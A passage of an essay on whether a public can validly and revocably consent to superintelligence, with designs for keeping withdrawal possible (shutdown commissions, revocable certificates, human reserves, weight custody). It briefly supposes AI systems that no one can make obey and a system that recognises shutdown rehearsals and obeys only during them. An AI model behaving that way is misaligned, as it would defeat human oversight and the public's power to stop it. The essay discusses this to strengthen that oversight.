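Hume describes a passenger who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The voters who approved superintelligence chose to board, so his passenger is closer to those who voted no or were born later. But if nobody can leave without drowning, staying aboard shows only that a passenger prefers the ship to drowning, not whether he accepts the captain's authority, and this applies even to those who chose to board.

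Suppose using a system harms someone by 60 and doing without it would harm him by 100. He keeps using it, just as a satisfied customer would. An observer can infer only that using it harms him by less than 100. If a substitute reduces the harm of leaving to 20, he leaves. As a system becomes entrenched, leaving it does more harm, so more people keep using it and their use becomes weaker evidence that they consent.

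Using a system also doesn't mean approving of it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how users complained in April 2025 that an update to ChatGPT had encouraged people to stop taking their medicines and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI reversed the update after about a week. If it had counted use as consent, it would have treated these users' visits as support, even though they were complaining.

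Continued use is sometimes good evidence of approval. A customer who could switch to a similar model tomorrow, and doesn't, probably prefers the one she has. Even then, she consents only to her own use. She can't stop the system from setting her neighbour's rent, guiding her country's missiles or reading her own scan at a hospital that has no other way to read it. A person who refuses to use superintelligence at all would still live in a society that runs on it. To treat continued use as renewed approval, a country would have to give its people a way to stop using the system without undue hardship, and a way to object to the uses they can't avoid.

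### Whether knowing that it is permanent is enough

The other defence of irrevocable consent draws more on Feinberg. If a public knows that its approval will be irrevocable and approves anyway, it has consented to irrevocability too. Nobody has deceived it, and outsiders who declare the vote invalid are substituting their own judgement for the voters'.

People sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship has passed. A public might similarly fear that it would panic after a minor accident and switch off systems that kept hospitals running. But Odysseus's crew were loyal to him, and they untied him once the danger was over. A public with that fear could require a delay before a shutdown takes effect without giving up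 the power to order one.

Allowing countries to give permanent approval can also harm those that would rather not give it. Chwang discusses an argument by the philosopher Russell Hardin, who borrows Mill's example of workers who want a nine-hour day. If the law lets each worker agree to ten hours for more money, employers may come to demand ten hours from everyone for the same daily pay. The workers may therefore all do better if none of them can agree to it. Chwang replies that research participants are in a stronger position, since they can usually do without the study. Countries competing for AI investment look more like the workers. If one country could validly promise never to withdraw its approval, companies could ask every other country for the same promise.

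These are reasons not to give irrevocable approval, but they don't show that an informed public couldn't consent to it. Whether it could depends partly on what voters would have to know, and the patient's consent is a useful comparison.

| | Patient before an amputation | Voter before an irrevocable approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the permission allows | One operation on one leg | Whatever the commanders, or the systems, later decide |
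| Who will act | A surgeon she can meet | Future ministers, owners and systems, many of them unknown |
| How it has gone for others | Surgeons have records of many patients | No country has tried it |
| What life is like afterwards | Other amputees can tell her | Nobody can tell the voter |
| When the permission ends | When the operation ends | Never |

Lack of experience alone doesn't prevent consent. In December 1967 Louis Washkansky became the first person to receive another human's heart, and he lived for 18 days. Nobody could have told him what life with a transplanted heart was like, but he could understand that doctors had never done this before and that he would probably die soon without it. Voters could likewise understand that they were taking a gamble on superintelligence. Mill thought that if a bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, people should warn a traveller and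 then let him cross.

Washkansky gambled on the result of one operation. Voters would also be gambling on orders that nobody had yet given, from people or systems that might not yet exist. More information about the present would help them only a little, because they would need to know how the systems would behave after years of changes, who would control them by then, and what those people would want. Developers don't know this either. OpenAI failed to spot the problem with its ChatGPT update before release, even though the update was a small change to a product it ran itself. A voter could still accept all of this blindly. But under Feinberg's standard, a choice must be more voluntary as the possible harm grows larger and harder to reverse, and a factual mistake about anything important makes it less voluntary.

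A public could at least avoid being mistaken about whether its approval is permanent. Suppose that 55 per cent vote yes, and that one in five of them believe a later vote could reverse the decision. Then only 44 per cent of voters have knowingly approved something permanent. The vote would count as informed consent to irrevocability only if the ballot asked about it directly. Asking honestly would be hard, because a law might describe the approval as revocable when, a few years later, nobody could carry out a withdrawal. Before the first system was running, voters would need a realistic estimate of how long each of the four conditions of effective withdrawal was likely to hold.

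## Whether a majority may decide what later majorities cannot undo

Suppose 55 per cent of voters approve superintelligence permanently, and all of them understand what they are doing. The other 45 per cent did not agree, but they will live under the same systems. Unlike a patient who consents to the amputation of her own leg, the majority also decides for the people it outvoted, for children and for people not yet born.

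People who lose a vote usually obey the result because their votes counted equally, they accept the system even when they dislike a decision, and the alternative may be violence. They may also win next time. The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, quotes this line and adds that it means little unless later voters can reverse a law's consequences as well as the law itself.

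The losers also have to see themselves as part of the group that voted. Urfalino argues that a majority can bind the outvoted only if the voters form a collective body, not just a collection of individuals. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, argues that majority rule works in the European Union only if outvoted minorities accept decisions instead of leaving, and that a nation outvoted in Brussels is a majority at home. Wales was outvoted in a similar way in 1957, when the British Parliament let Liverpool flood the Tryweryn valley for a reservoir although almost every Welsh MP opposed it. No later vote could bring back the village of Capel Celyn, and its loss strengthened the movement for Welsh self-government.

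### The West German dispute over nuclear power and missiles

In the early 1980s, West Germans were divided over nuclear power plants and NATO's plan to station new American nuclear missiles in their country. Parliament approved the missiles in November 1983 by 286 votes to 226. Many opponents did not accept that the vote settled the matter, and some blockaded military bases.

The political scientists Claus Offe and Bernd Guggenberger asked whether the opponents had a point. In 1984 they edited a collection of essays, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"). Offe's essay on majority decisions also appears in his *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (2003). Their argument about irreversible decisions is roughly as follows.

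1. A minority has reason to obey a majority because it may become the majority later and reverse the decision.
2. Some decisions have effects that no later majority can reverse.
3. A minority that loses such a decision lacks this reason to obey it.
4. Majority rule therefore has less authority over such decisions, or none.

Offe's main example was radioactive waste. He wrote that it would shape the lives of future generations for thousands of years, like a fact of nature, and he put military decisions in the same class. In the foreword to the 2003 book, he writes that the general idea behind such criticism is that every political institution rests on assumptions about the conditions in which it operates, and its claim to bind people weakens if those assumptions turn out to be false.

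### Where the argument is weak

Losers have reasons to obey besides the chance of winning later. In *Zur Rechtfertigung des Mehrheitsprinzips in der Demokratie* (1987), the legal philosopher Reinhold Zippelius thought that keeping the peace was one, and that it mattered most when a nation's existence was at stake. People rarely start a civil war over minor questions, so the major ones most need a binding procedure. He added that if the majority could not decide, some minority that claimed to know better would have to, and its rivals could make the same claim.

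The need to keep the peace is a good reply to anyone who thinks an outvoted minority may take over. But it doesn't show that the majority keeps its full authority, because it would also be a reason to obey a stable dictatorship. Zippelius himself says that order alone doesn't justify a regime, since even a concentration camp is orderly.

It is also hard to say which decisions are irreversible. Stationing the missiles turned out to be reversible, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to destroy them and had done so by the middle of 1991. Nobody could have reversed a nuclear war, so the argument applied to a risk that the missiles created and not to stationing them.

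Nuclear waste is a better example, but an unusual one. Andrae separates effects that nobody can reverse from those that people could reverse only at prohibitive cost, and considers the second kind much more important in practice. His examples include currency reforms and the change from a planned economy to a market economy. If majorities had no authority over anything very expensive to undo, they could decide little of importance.

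### Jefferson's nineteen years

Two centuries earlier, Thomas Jefferson had asked whether one generation "has a right to bind another", in a letter he wrote in Paris on 6 September (*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*). He considered it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living" (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*). People with a usufruct may use a property and keep what it produces, but they don't own it and may not ruin it for whoever has it next.

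Jefferson then used French mortality tables to work out how long a generation's authority lasts. He calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should expire within that time.

He expected the objection that a new generation could repeal any law it disliked. He answered that a power of repeal is not as good as an expiry date, because unfair representation, bribery and organised factions can all prevent a majority from getting its way. An approval of superintelligence that stays in force until it is repealed has the same weakness.

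Madison replied that the living owe something for the improvements they inherit from the dead, as the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises. A debt that paid for independence, for instance, also benefits people born later. He also thought property would lose its value whenever the laws protecting it were about to lapse. Most later commentators have agreed with Madison that Jefferson's proposal was impractical, according to a Coursera course on the letter. But Madison's reply is about sharing costs. Later generations may owe something for medicines a superintelligent system has designed, but that doesn't mean they must let it govern them.

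People now live longer than they did in Jefferson's time, but most majorities are far from unanimous. Suppose that everyone gains the vote at 18 and dies at 82, and that all age groups are the same size and vote alike. One sixty-fourth of the electorate is then replaced each year. If a share y votes yes, the yes-voters fall to half of the electorate after

t = 64 × (1 − 1/(2y)) years.

| Share voting yes | Years until yes-voters are only half of the electorate |
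|---|---|
| 51% | 1 |
| 55% | 6 |
| 60% | 11 |
| Two thirds | 16 |
| 75% | 21 |
| 100% | 32 |

The table shows only how long the people who gave the approval remain a majority. New voters may agree with them, so an approval can stay popular for much longer. In the example of a public that regrets its approval after five years, deaths and new voters alone would by then have reduced the original majority from 55 per cent to less than 51 per cent.

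### Parliaments and their successors

Under British law, no Parliament can bind its successors, though there is no general expiry date for laws like the one Jefferson proposed. An Act of 1919 set the compensation for land that public authorities bought compulsorily, and provided that conflicting rules would have no effect. The Housing Act of 1925 set less generous terms. In 1934, when the property company Ellen Street Estates claimed compensation on the older terms, the Court of Appeal held that the later Act prevailed despite the 1919 provision.

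Under this principle, Parliament can't make its approval of superintelligence legally irrevocable, and it can't give a ban lasting protection either. If ControlAI's bill required two thirds of MPs to lift the ban, a later Parliament could first repeal that requirement by a simple majority. Parliament got around a similar requirement in 2019. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two thirds of MPs to agree to an early election. Boris Johnson's government failed three times to get them, so it passed a short Act setting an election date, which needed only a simple majority.

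The principle protects Parliament's legal power but not its practical power. After Canada had become self-governing, Lord Sankey wrote in a 1935 judgment that the British Parliament could still legislate for Canada as a matter of abstract law, but that this was "theory and has no relation to realities". A Parliament that voted to shut down a system it could not control would likewise have the legal authority to do so but not the practical power.

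### Holmes and Waldron on binding the future

Stephen Holmes, an American political theorist, defended decisions that bind later majorities in the essay "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988). He argued that limits can create powers. The rules of grammar restrict how people combine words, but without them nobody could say anything. Likewise, voters who had to agree on how to run an election before each one might never get round to governing. A generation that binds its successors to fair procedures and free speech therefore leaves them better able to make decisions and correct mistakes.

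Holmes's argument justifies a restriction only if the restriction helps later people govern themselves. An approval that put a superintelligent system permanently in charge would prevent them from doing so. A permanent ban on superintelligence isn't clearly justified either, because it settles a policy rather than a procedure. Its supporters could argue, though, that it protects every procedure.

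In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejected the comparison between a constitution and a person who binds herself. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before drinking knows that her judgement will be worse later, but disagreement among voters about rights is not a sign of impaired judgement. When a majority puts its view beyond the reach of later majorities, one side of a reasonable dispute keeps the other from winning in future.

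Waldron illustrated this with a woman called Bridget who is torn between religious beliefs. One day she makes up her mind, locks away her theology books and gives a friend the key, telling him never to return it. Weeks later her doubts return and she asks for it. If the friend refuses, he takes sides in her argument with herself. Similarly, if a public made its approval of superintelligence irrevocable to guard against panic, a later majority might want to withdraw it because of new evidence. Waldron's argument applies equally to a ban that nobody could lift.

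Waldron and Holmes would disagree about a case like Italy's. In June 1946, 54 per cent of Italians voted to replace the monarchy with a republic. Lawyers disputed at the time which majority the referendum required, according to a footnote in Bobbio (1984), *Die Mehrheitsregel*. The constitution of 1948 then barred any amendment that would end the republic. Waldron could object that royalists have since had no lawful way to restore the monarchy, however many Italians they persuade. Holmes could answer that Italians lost one option but kept the power to choose everyone who governs them. Neither argument supports a vote that would end later voters' power altogether. Waldron accepted that a people could vote for a dictatorship, but said that this wouldn't make the dictatorship democratic.

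### Irreversible effects and the power to decide again

Democracies often make irreversible decisions. When a parliament votes to go to war, no later vote can bring back the people killed. In 1886, Tasmania's lower house voted by 12 to 11 to pay a bounty for killing thylacines, striped marsupials that farmers blamed for taking sheep. The government paid more than 2,000 bounties, and the last known thylacine died in 1936. The bounty was one of the causes of the extinction.

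Offe and Guggenberger's argument fails as a general rule about irreversible effects, because a decision not to act can also have them. If a town council votes against a sea wall and a flood destroys the harbour, the loss is as permanent as that of a valley flooded for a reservoir. Any deaths that result from delaying superintelligence are equally irreversible. If majorities had no authority over anything irreversible, they could neither approve superintelligence nor refuse it.

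The Tasmanian vote left later Tasmanians without thylacines, but they still elected parliaments and could protect other animals, compensate farmers or create a national park. A vote to put Tasmania permanently under a body that nobody could remove would have taken all of those decisions from them. Majorities routinely make decisions with irreversible effects and, on the whole, do so legitimately. A decision that ends later voters' power to decide is much harder to defend, because the equal say that gave the majority its authority belongs to later voters too.

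Zippelius, who defended majority rule against its German critics, drew the same limit. He argued that majority rule depends on treating each person's judgement as equal, so a majority may not abolish people's continuing and equal say. For this reason, Germany's constitution protects democracy and human dignity from any amendment.

### Which kind of decision superintelligence would be

Whether approving superintelligence resembles the vote on thylacines depends on what happens afterwards.

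| Situation after approval | What later voters can still decide |
|---|---|
| The systems obey the government, and the country could manage without them | Whether to keep them, though some effects would remain |
| The systems obey, but a shutdown would kill many people | Formally the same, but one of the options is ruinous |
| The country can stop its own systems, but others run abroad | What happens at home, as long as foreign systems leave it alone |
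| Nobody can make the systems or their commanders obey | Nothing that the systems or their commanders oppose |

Approval would be an ordinary majority decision in the first row of the table and would end self-government in the last. The rows between them are harder to classify. Andrae describes an option that exists only formally because the consequences of using it would be too severe, and a shutdown that would kill a tenth of the population would be such an option. A country could also move to a later row without holding another vote, as its hospitals came to rely on the systems or the systems' owners grew stronger.

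In the last case, later voters would lose their power even if they liked the results. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who held that anyone who can interfere in people's lives without being controlled by them dominates them, even if he never interferes. By that standard, a benevolent superintelligent system that nobody could overrule would still dominate the people it served.

Nobody would know on the day of the vote which row the country would end up in. Uncertainty alone doesn't disqualify a majority from deciding. Parliaments declare war by simple majority, although a defeat could end self-government. If the chance of losing control of superintelligence were one in a million, few people would demand a special procedure. If it were one in five, approval would be closer to a vote to abolish voting that had a one-in-five chance of taking effect. Offe and Guggenberger's argument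 is strong when narrowed to the claim that a majority's authority weakens as its decision becomes more likely to be the last. But there is no agreed probability at which that authority ends, and voters would also disagree about the odds.

A refusal could also end later voters' power, for example if a hostile country built superintelligence first and used it for conquest. An international body that enforced a ban might do the same if it became too strong for any electorate to control. Otherwise, a refusal leaves the next electorate free to approve.

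### What a supermajority would add

A country could require a supermajority of voters, rather than a simple majority, to approve superintelligence. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. A supermajority requirement favours refusal. A country has a reason for that bias if a later vote can correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval.

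A higher threshold protects well against decisions made in a passing mood. Suppose that long-run support for approval is 48 per cent, and that daily support varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Approval would win a simple majority on about 25 per cent of days, but would reach a threshold of 55 per cent on only 1 per cent of days. If long-run support were 57 per cent, however, a two-thirds requirement would block approval on more than 99.9 per cent of days, even though a clear majority supported it in the long run.

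A supermajority also leaves fewer people on the losing side, and by the earlier table the approving majority takes longer to die out. But it doesn't give the remaining losers a way to reverse the decision later. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, by 444 votes to 94, more than the two thirds the constitution required. The vote was far from free, since the Nazis had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding and had filled the building with stormtroopers. But even a free vote of the same size would have left Germans without a parliament that could reverse the decision.

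### Repeated votes and vetoes

Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament passes the same text twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for superintelligence would give opponents time to campaign and let some new voters take part. It would also make approval by mistake much less likely, as the earlier arithmetic on repeated votes shows.

The voters would still lack evidence from actual use, because both votes would come before deployment. A vote held some years after deployment could draw on such evidence if somebody had collected it. Dai and colleagues propose systems through which the public could report problems with AI, modelled partly on the American system that collects reports of possible vaccine side effects. They know of no such public system for AI in mainstream use. People use social media instead, but it mostly brings out problems that make entertaining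 posts. Even with that evidence, a later vote would restore the losers' second chance only if the country could still withdraw the superintelligence.

A minority veto would protect the losers directly. Poland had an extreme version, the *liberum veto*, which let a single member of parliament block all the legislation of a session. By the eighteenth century its parliament could pass almost nothing, and Zippelius cites the veto as proof that a state can't function if everyone has to agree. In an electorate of 50 million, if one person in a thousand objected, there would be 50,000 vetoes.

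A country could limit the veto to certain groups, but it would have to choose which ones. In Northern Ireland's assembly, 30 members can demand that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists. The rule exists to protect each community from the other, yet in 2015 unionists used it to block same-sex marriage after a narrow majority had voted for it. With superintelligence, almost everyone could claim to be at risk. The sick might have as much reason to ask for a veto over rejecting it as others have to ask for one over approving it. People not yet born would have the most at stake, but someone would have to vote on their behalf.

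Zippelius offers outvoted citizens a different protection, the freedom to emigrate, because nobody should have to live under a political system that they reject completely. That freedom would help opponents of superintelligence a good deal if some countries had refused it and could keep its effects out, but not if the systems' power reached everywhere.

### Approvals that no vote could make valid

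If a majority may not abolish people's continuing say, neither may a larger majority. Even a unanimous vote would include only people alive and old enough to take part. On this view, no procedure could validly approve a superintelligent system that would end later voters' power.

The limit on majorities gives nobody else the right to decide in the voters' place. Bangert's *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* discusses the philosopher Hans Jonas, who considered whether a benevolent tyrant might have to replace democratic institutions to prevent a catastrophe. Such a tyrant would take away the power that the limit protects. If no vote can validly approve a superintelligence that later majorities cannot undo, the country continues without it. An ordinary majority can maintain this refusal because a later majority can end it.

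Someone would still have to enforce the limit. A German court could strike down a law that violated the protected parts of the constitution, but no British court can strike down an Act of Parliament. If a hostile country was about to build superintelligence, voters might face a serious risk to self-government whichever way they voted. Necessity might then justify approval, but the people who voted against it would still not have consented.

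None of this prevents a simple majority from approving systems that later voters could stop.

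## Arrangements meant to keep approval revocable

A country that wants its voters to be able to stop superintelligence later has to make most of the preparations before the first system runs. It needs a separate arrangement for each of the four conditions of effective withdrawal, because any of them can fail alone. If each condition had a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all four would still hold after five years would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the country ensured that three could not fail but left the fourth with the same yearly risk, the chance would still be only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

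### A body that does not depend on the system

The first condition is that the public can still decide freely and has the legal power to act. A legislature normally holds that power, but after deployment its members might get their briefings, speeches and polling from the systems they have to judge. A country could therefore also let a second body, such as a small commission, order the systems shut down. The commission would have its own budget and experts and would work without superintelligent help. Its only power over the systems would be to stop them, so anyone who captured it would gain little.

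Rost argues that overriding a superintelligent system must not require abilities that the overriding institution lacks. The commission could therefore act on signs that people can check for themselves, such as an unexplained rise in deaths, money that auditors can't trace, or an operator that turns inspectors away. It shouldn't have to prove that the system's medical advice is wrong, which perhaps no human could do.

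A lot depends on what happens when the commission does nothing. If the systems run until it objects, their owners only need to delay it, for example with lawsuits. If the systems stop unless the commission renews their permission every six months, delay hurts the owners. But then a few absent members could block a renewal and accidentally shut down the hospitals. And once the hospitals couldn't manage without the systems, the commission would probably renew permission every time, even if it disapproved of the systems.

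Rost also cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to grow. Voters would need ways to replace the commission's members and to order a shutdown the commission opposed.

Developers could make commitments of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct the company wants from its models. In it, Anthropic says that giving AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible. But Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. Many small extensions of autonomy could add up to power that nobody can take back, even if nobody decided to grant it. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution without asking voters, because it is company policy.

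### Certificates that a regulator can revoke

The second condition is that the people who run the systems carry out the order. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence that computers could check automatically.

A regulator would assess one deployment at a time, meaning one system in one country for one use, such as sorting patients in a hospital. It would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on five things: risk, how well the system follows human aims and professional rules, effects on outsiders, human control, and the quality of its records. Every score must reach a minimum, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for weak human control. This rule only works if a high risk score means low risk. For dangerous uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the minimum. A control score of 82, give or take 9, would fail a minimum of 75 because the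 true score might be 73.

A deployment that passes gets a digitally signed certificate, which lists its permitted uses, any conditions, an expiry date and whether the regulator has revoked it. The certificate contains a digital fingerprint of the evidence behind the decision, so nobody can secretly change the record. Hospitals, ports and insurers could check it before relying on the system. The regulator could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a change in the rules.

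Saparning designed the certificates for safety, but a legislature could use them to carry out a withdrawal. A new ban would count as a change in the rules, so the regulator could revoke every certificate on the day the ban took effect. The regulator could also revoke only some, for instance by removing the systems from the criminal courts but leaving them in hospitals. The European Commission's recall power, which relies on requests and fines, is much less precise.

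A system can keep running after its certificate has been revoked or has expired. To stop it, either the chips would have to be designed not to run a system without a valid certificate, or someone would have to cut the power to operators who lacked one.

Designers would also have to decide what happens when a hospital's computers can't reach the register of certificates. If the system keeps running, an operator can ignore a revocation by disconnecting from the register. If it stops, a fault in the register shuts down the system in every hospital at once. Web browser designers face the same choice about checking whether a website's security certificate is still valid, and browsers have often loaded the site when the check got no answer.

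### People who can still do the work

A country could meet the third condition, that losing the systems be bearable, by keeping people in practice at the work the systems do. The U.S. Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars but brought the lessons back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Hospitals could likewise have doctors work one day in five without the system.

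Suppose the system lets each worker do ten times as much as before. If workers spend a fifth of their time working without it, output per worker falls from 10 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, a loss of 18 per cent. This preserves their skills, but after a shutdown each worker would produce 1 instead of 8.2, so the hospital could treat only about an eighth as many patients.

To do better, the hospital would have to keep more trained people than it needs while the system runs. The table describes a service that needed 100 workers before the system arrived and needs 10 with its full help.

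| Workers kept | Share of the work they could do after a shutdown | Labour saved while the system runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 30 | 30% | 70% |
| 60 | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | None |

The public approved the system partly to save labour, and the more patients people remain able to treat without it, the less labour it saves. A country could keep more of that saving by maintaining human backup only for essential services, or by using reservists who work elsewhere and return to practise. But if a few months with an AI tool did weaken the Polish endoscopists' skills, reservists would have to practise often. To remain able to stop using superintelligence, a country would also have to keep tasks that only superintelligence can do out of its essential services. It might have to turn down a cheaper power grid because its engineers couldn't run it.

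Only a test would show whether the reserve was large enough. A regulator could switch the systems off in one region for an hour, then a day, then a week, and publish a list of the services that failed. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program similarly switches off the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers find weaknesses early. The regulator's test would also check the second condition by showing whether operators and systems obeyed.

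Rehearsing a shutdown can do harm. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply. A rehearsal long enough to be informative might kill patients, but a short one in a single region proves little, because the region can borrow doctors and electricity from its neighbours and everyone knows the system will soon be back. A capable system might also recognise rehearsals and obey only during them. After twenty successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if the real shutdown resembled the rehearsals.

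Approving superintelligence in stages would limit how much a country had to rehearse. The country might first permit it in medical research, then in hospitals, and later in power grids and ministries, with a new decision before each stage. Dai and colleagues want whoever collects the public's reports about an AI system to act when the reports form certain patterns. A country could similarly announce which findings would block the next stage. But people can report only what they notice, and few would notice a theft of the system's weights or a slow loss of political influence.

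Deploying superintelligence in stages makes it easier to reverse one stage than to withdraw altogether. If each of five stages adds 20 units to the effort of withdrawal, reversing the latest stage always takes 20, but giving up superintelligence after the fifth takes 100. Each stage also creates new users, who will probably campaign for the next one.

### Custody of the weights

The fourth condition is that the system does not return. A revocable approval can meet it only by forbidding open release from the start, because nobody can recall published weights. A country could go further and transfer the weights from the company to a public custodian, which would keep them in a few guarded data centres. The company's customers could still send questions and receive answers, but they would never have access to the weights.

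The custodian could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five institutions, such as the supreme court, the regulator and the larger parties in parliament, so that loading the system required any three parts. If three institutions refused, nobody could start it. But a running system's weights are already decrypted, so refusing would have an effect only if the custodian restarted the system regularly or had some other way to stop it.

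Governments have tried this kind of custody with smallpox. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, they destroyed their remaining samples of the virus or sent them to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, some of which still contained live virus. A custodian of model weights would also have to guard against theft by copying, which leaves the original file in place.

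The risk of theft grows with the number of sites that hold a copy of the system. If each site has a 2 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in any year, five sites have a 60 per cent chance of getting through five years without a theft. For 50 sites the chance is below 1 per cent. A country that wanted to keep withdrawal possible would therefore want few sites, even though having many would help it provide fast, reliable service everywhere.

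Custody also has political drawbacks. Outside researchers would find it harder to examine the system, and whoever controlled the custodian would control the most capable machine in the country. Dividing the key helps prevent such control only if the five institutions are independent of one another.

### The price of an easy exit

Most of these arrangements make withdrawal cheaper by limiting use of the system, so they also reduce the benefits for which the public approved it. In the earlier worked example, immediate approval was worth 40 on average. If safeguards took away 18 per cent of the 100 units of benefit in the good case but reduced the loss in the bad case from 200 to 50, it would be worth

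0.8 × 82 − 0.2 × 50 = 55.6.

Such safeguards would be worth having unless they removed more than 37.5 per cent of the benefits. On these numbers, they improve early approval, but its value of 55.6 is still below the 72 from waiting.

The calculation assumes that the safeguards last. In 2006 California began buying mobile hospitals and more than 2,000 ventilators for a pandemic. It stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011 to save a few million dollars a year, and no longer had the system when Covid-19 arrived. Thousands of radiologists kept in reserve would look just as wasteful after ten years without an emergency, especially if a rival country had none and was growing faster.

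### The British search for a nuclear waste site

Such arrangements weaken with time, so a government might prefer to guarantee the right of withdrawal only until a publicly stated date. Britain does this in its search for a place to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste.

The UK's proposed nuclear waste disposal facility would be a set of tunnels and vaults up to a kilometre below the ground or the seabed. According to Cooper's *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (2026), it could open in the 2050s and cost between £20 billion and £53 billion in 2017–18 prices. Nuclear Waste Services, the public body that would build it, needs a suitable site and a willing community. The UK Government's *Managing Radioactive Substances and Nuclear Decommissioning* (2024) sets out the steps.

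1. Anyone may propose an area. If the developer thinks it has potential, they inform the local councils and form a working group.
2. The working group sets up a community partnership of residents, local organisations, the developer and at least one main council. Local projects can then receive up to £1 million a year.
3. The government decides where the developer may drill deep boreholes. The investigation takes 10 to 15 years, and the funding rises to as much as £2.5 million a year.
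4. Residents of the wards directly affected take a "test of public support", which may be a referendum, a consultation or an opinion poll.
5. If the result is positive, the developer applies for planning consent and nuclear licences. Building the first vaults takes about ten years.

According to the developer's handbook, *Community Guidance*, a community may withdraw for any reason until it takes the test. The decision belongs to the main councils in the partnership, which must all agree but don't have to ask residents first. The developer can also withdraw, for example if it expects residents to vote no.

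Each community gets only one test of public support. Nuclear Waste Services' *What is a Test of Public Support?* explains that a negative result ends the search there, while a positive one ends the community's right of withdrawal. Supporters therefore can't repeat the test until they win, though the councils choose when to hold it. Residents who change their minds after a positive result can still take part in the planning and licensing consultations, but they can no longer stop the project by themselves.

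### The communities that left

No community has yet reached the test, and several areas have dropped out. Cumbria County Council ended an earlier search in 2013, although two district councils wanted to continue. In the present search, the developer dropped Allerdale, in Cumbria, in 2023 because it found too little suitable rock. East Riding of Yorkshire Council withdrew South Holderness in 2024, within weeks of the proposal becoming public.

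Theddlethorpe in Lincolnshire left the search in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the county council's new executive, dominated by Reform UK, voted to withdraw, and that the search there could not continue without the council. Voters had changed their council, and the new one ended a process that the old one had joined. Revocable approval should work this way, but withdrawing was easy because nobody had built anything and no service depended on the project.

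Other people bore the consequences. Turner writes in *Nuclear waste disposal* that Theddlethorpe seemed to have the most promising geology of the areas under consideration, and he wants the government to put geology ahead of local consent. West Cumbria is now the only area left. According to Cooper, about 80 per cent of the most hazardous waste is already there, at the Sellafield nuclear site. In November 2026 residents were still waiting for a decision on boreholes, and one councillor feared the community would get frustrated and "walk away from the process".

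A community's right to withdraw from the UK's search for a nuclear waste site rests on government policy, which the government might change. It reserves the right to explore other approaches if the current one looks unlikely to work. Cumbria County Council refused to continue in 2013. A reorganisation abolished the council ten years later, and the search has returned to the same part of the country.

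### Why the right ends at the test

The government consulted on the rule in 2018. BEIS's *Summary of Responses to the Consultation Working with Communities* (2018), from the business and energy department of the time, reports that 52 respondents agreed with the proposed right of withdrawal and 22 disagreed. Some feared that communities would be "trapped". Others wanted several tests, because circumstances would change and to be fair to later generations, and others wanted the right to last until the developer applied for planning consent.

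BEIS replied that residents would have the information they needed by the time of the test, because the developer would share what it had gathered for the planners and safety regulators. It rejected frequent tests because communities might then decide before they knew enough. That is a good reason not to hold the test early, but a poor one for refusing a second test later, when people would know more. Cost is probably another reason, since few governments would spend tens of billions of pounds on a site that residents could cancel halfway through.

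The right to withdraw would end at least about ten years before the first waste arrived. Nothing physically irreversible would have happened by then, so the deadline has more to do with protecting the project's investment and timetable than with what could still be undone.

### A point of no return announced in advance

Announcing the deadline improves the final decision. Nobody votes yes wrongly believing that the community can leave later, people with doubts know when they have to act on them, and the developer has to produce its evidence by then. Residents also learn what they are agreeing to, because the government wants a procedure for handling any major change in the kinds of waste to be settled before the test.

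These advantages go to the people who vote. Work on the facility would last about 175 years, so nearly everyone who lived beside it would be bound by a decision made before they were born. That is easier to accept for a waste site than for superintelligence, because the site doesn't govern its neighbours. They would still elect councils and a Parliament that could stop the work and pay for the consequences. If a government announced the date after which voters could never remove a superintelligent system from power, it would be honest about what they were losing, but the majority still wouldn't have the right to take away later voters' ability to remove it.

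The British deadline is also easy to identify because the government chose it. A government could set a legal deadline for superintelligence too, but the point of no return would depend on when somebody stole the weights, when too few people could still do the old work, or when the owners became too powerful to compel. If somebody stole the weights during testing, that point could pass before the public voted, without anyone knowing.

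At best, experts might offer a range for when approval could no longer be withdrawn. If they thought that point would come between two and eight years after deployment, with every moment equally likely, a country that wanted a 95 per cent chance of deciding in time would have to make its final decision after about two years and four months. The middle of the range is five years, so the country would probably give up more than half the experience it could have had before deciding. Experts would also have little basis for the range, since no country has deployed such a system.

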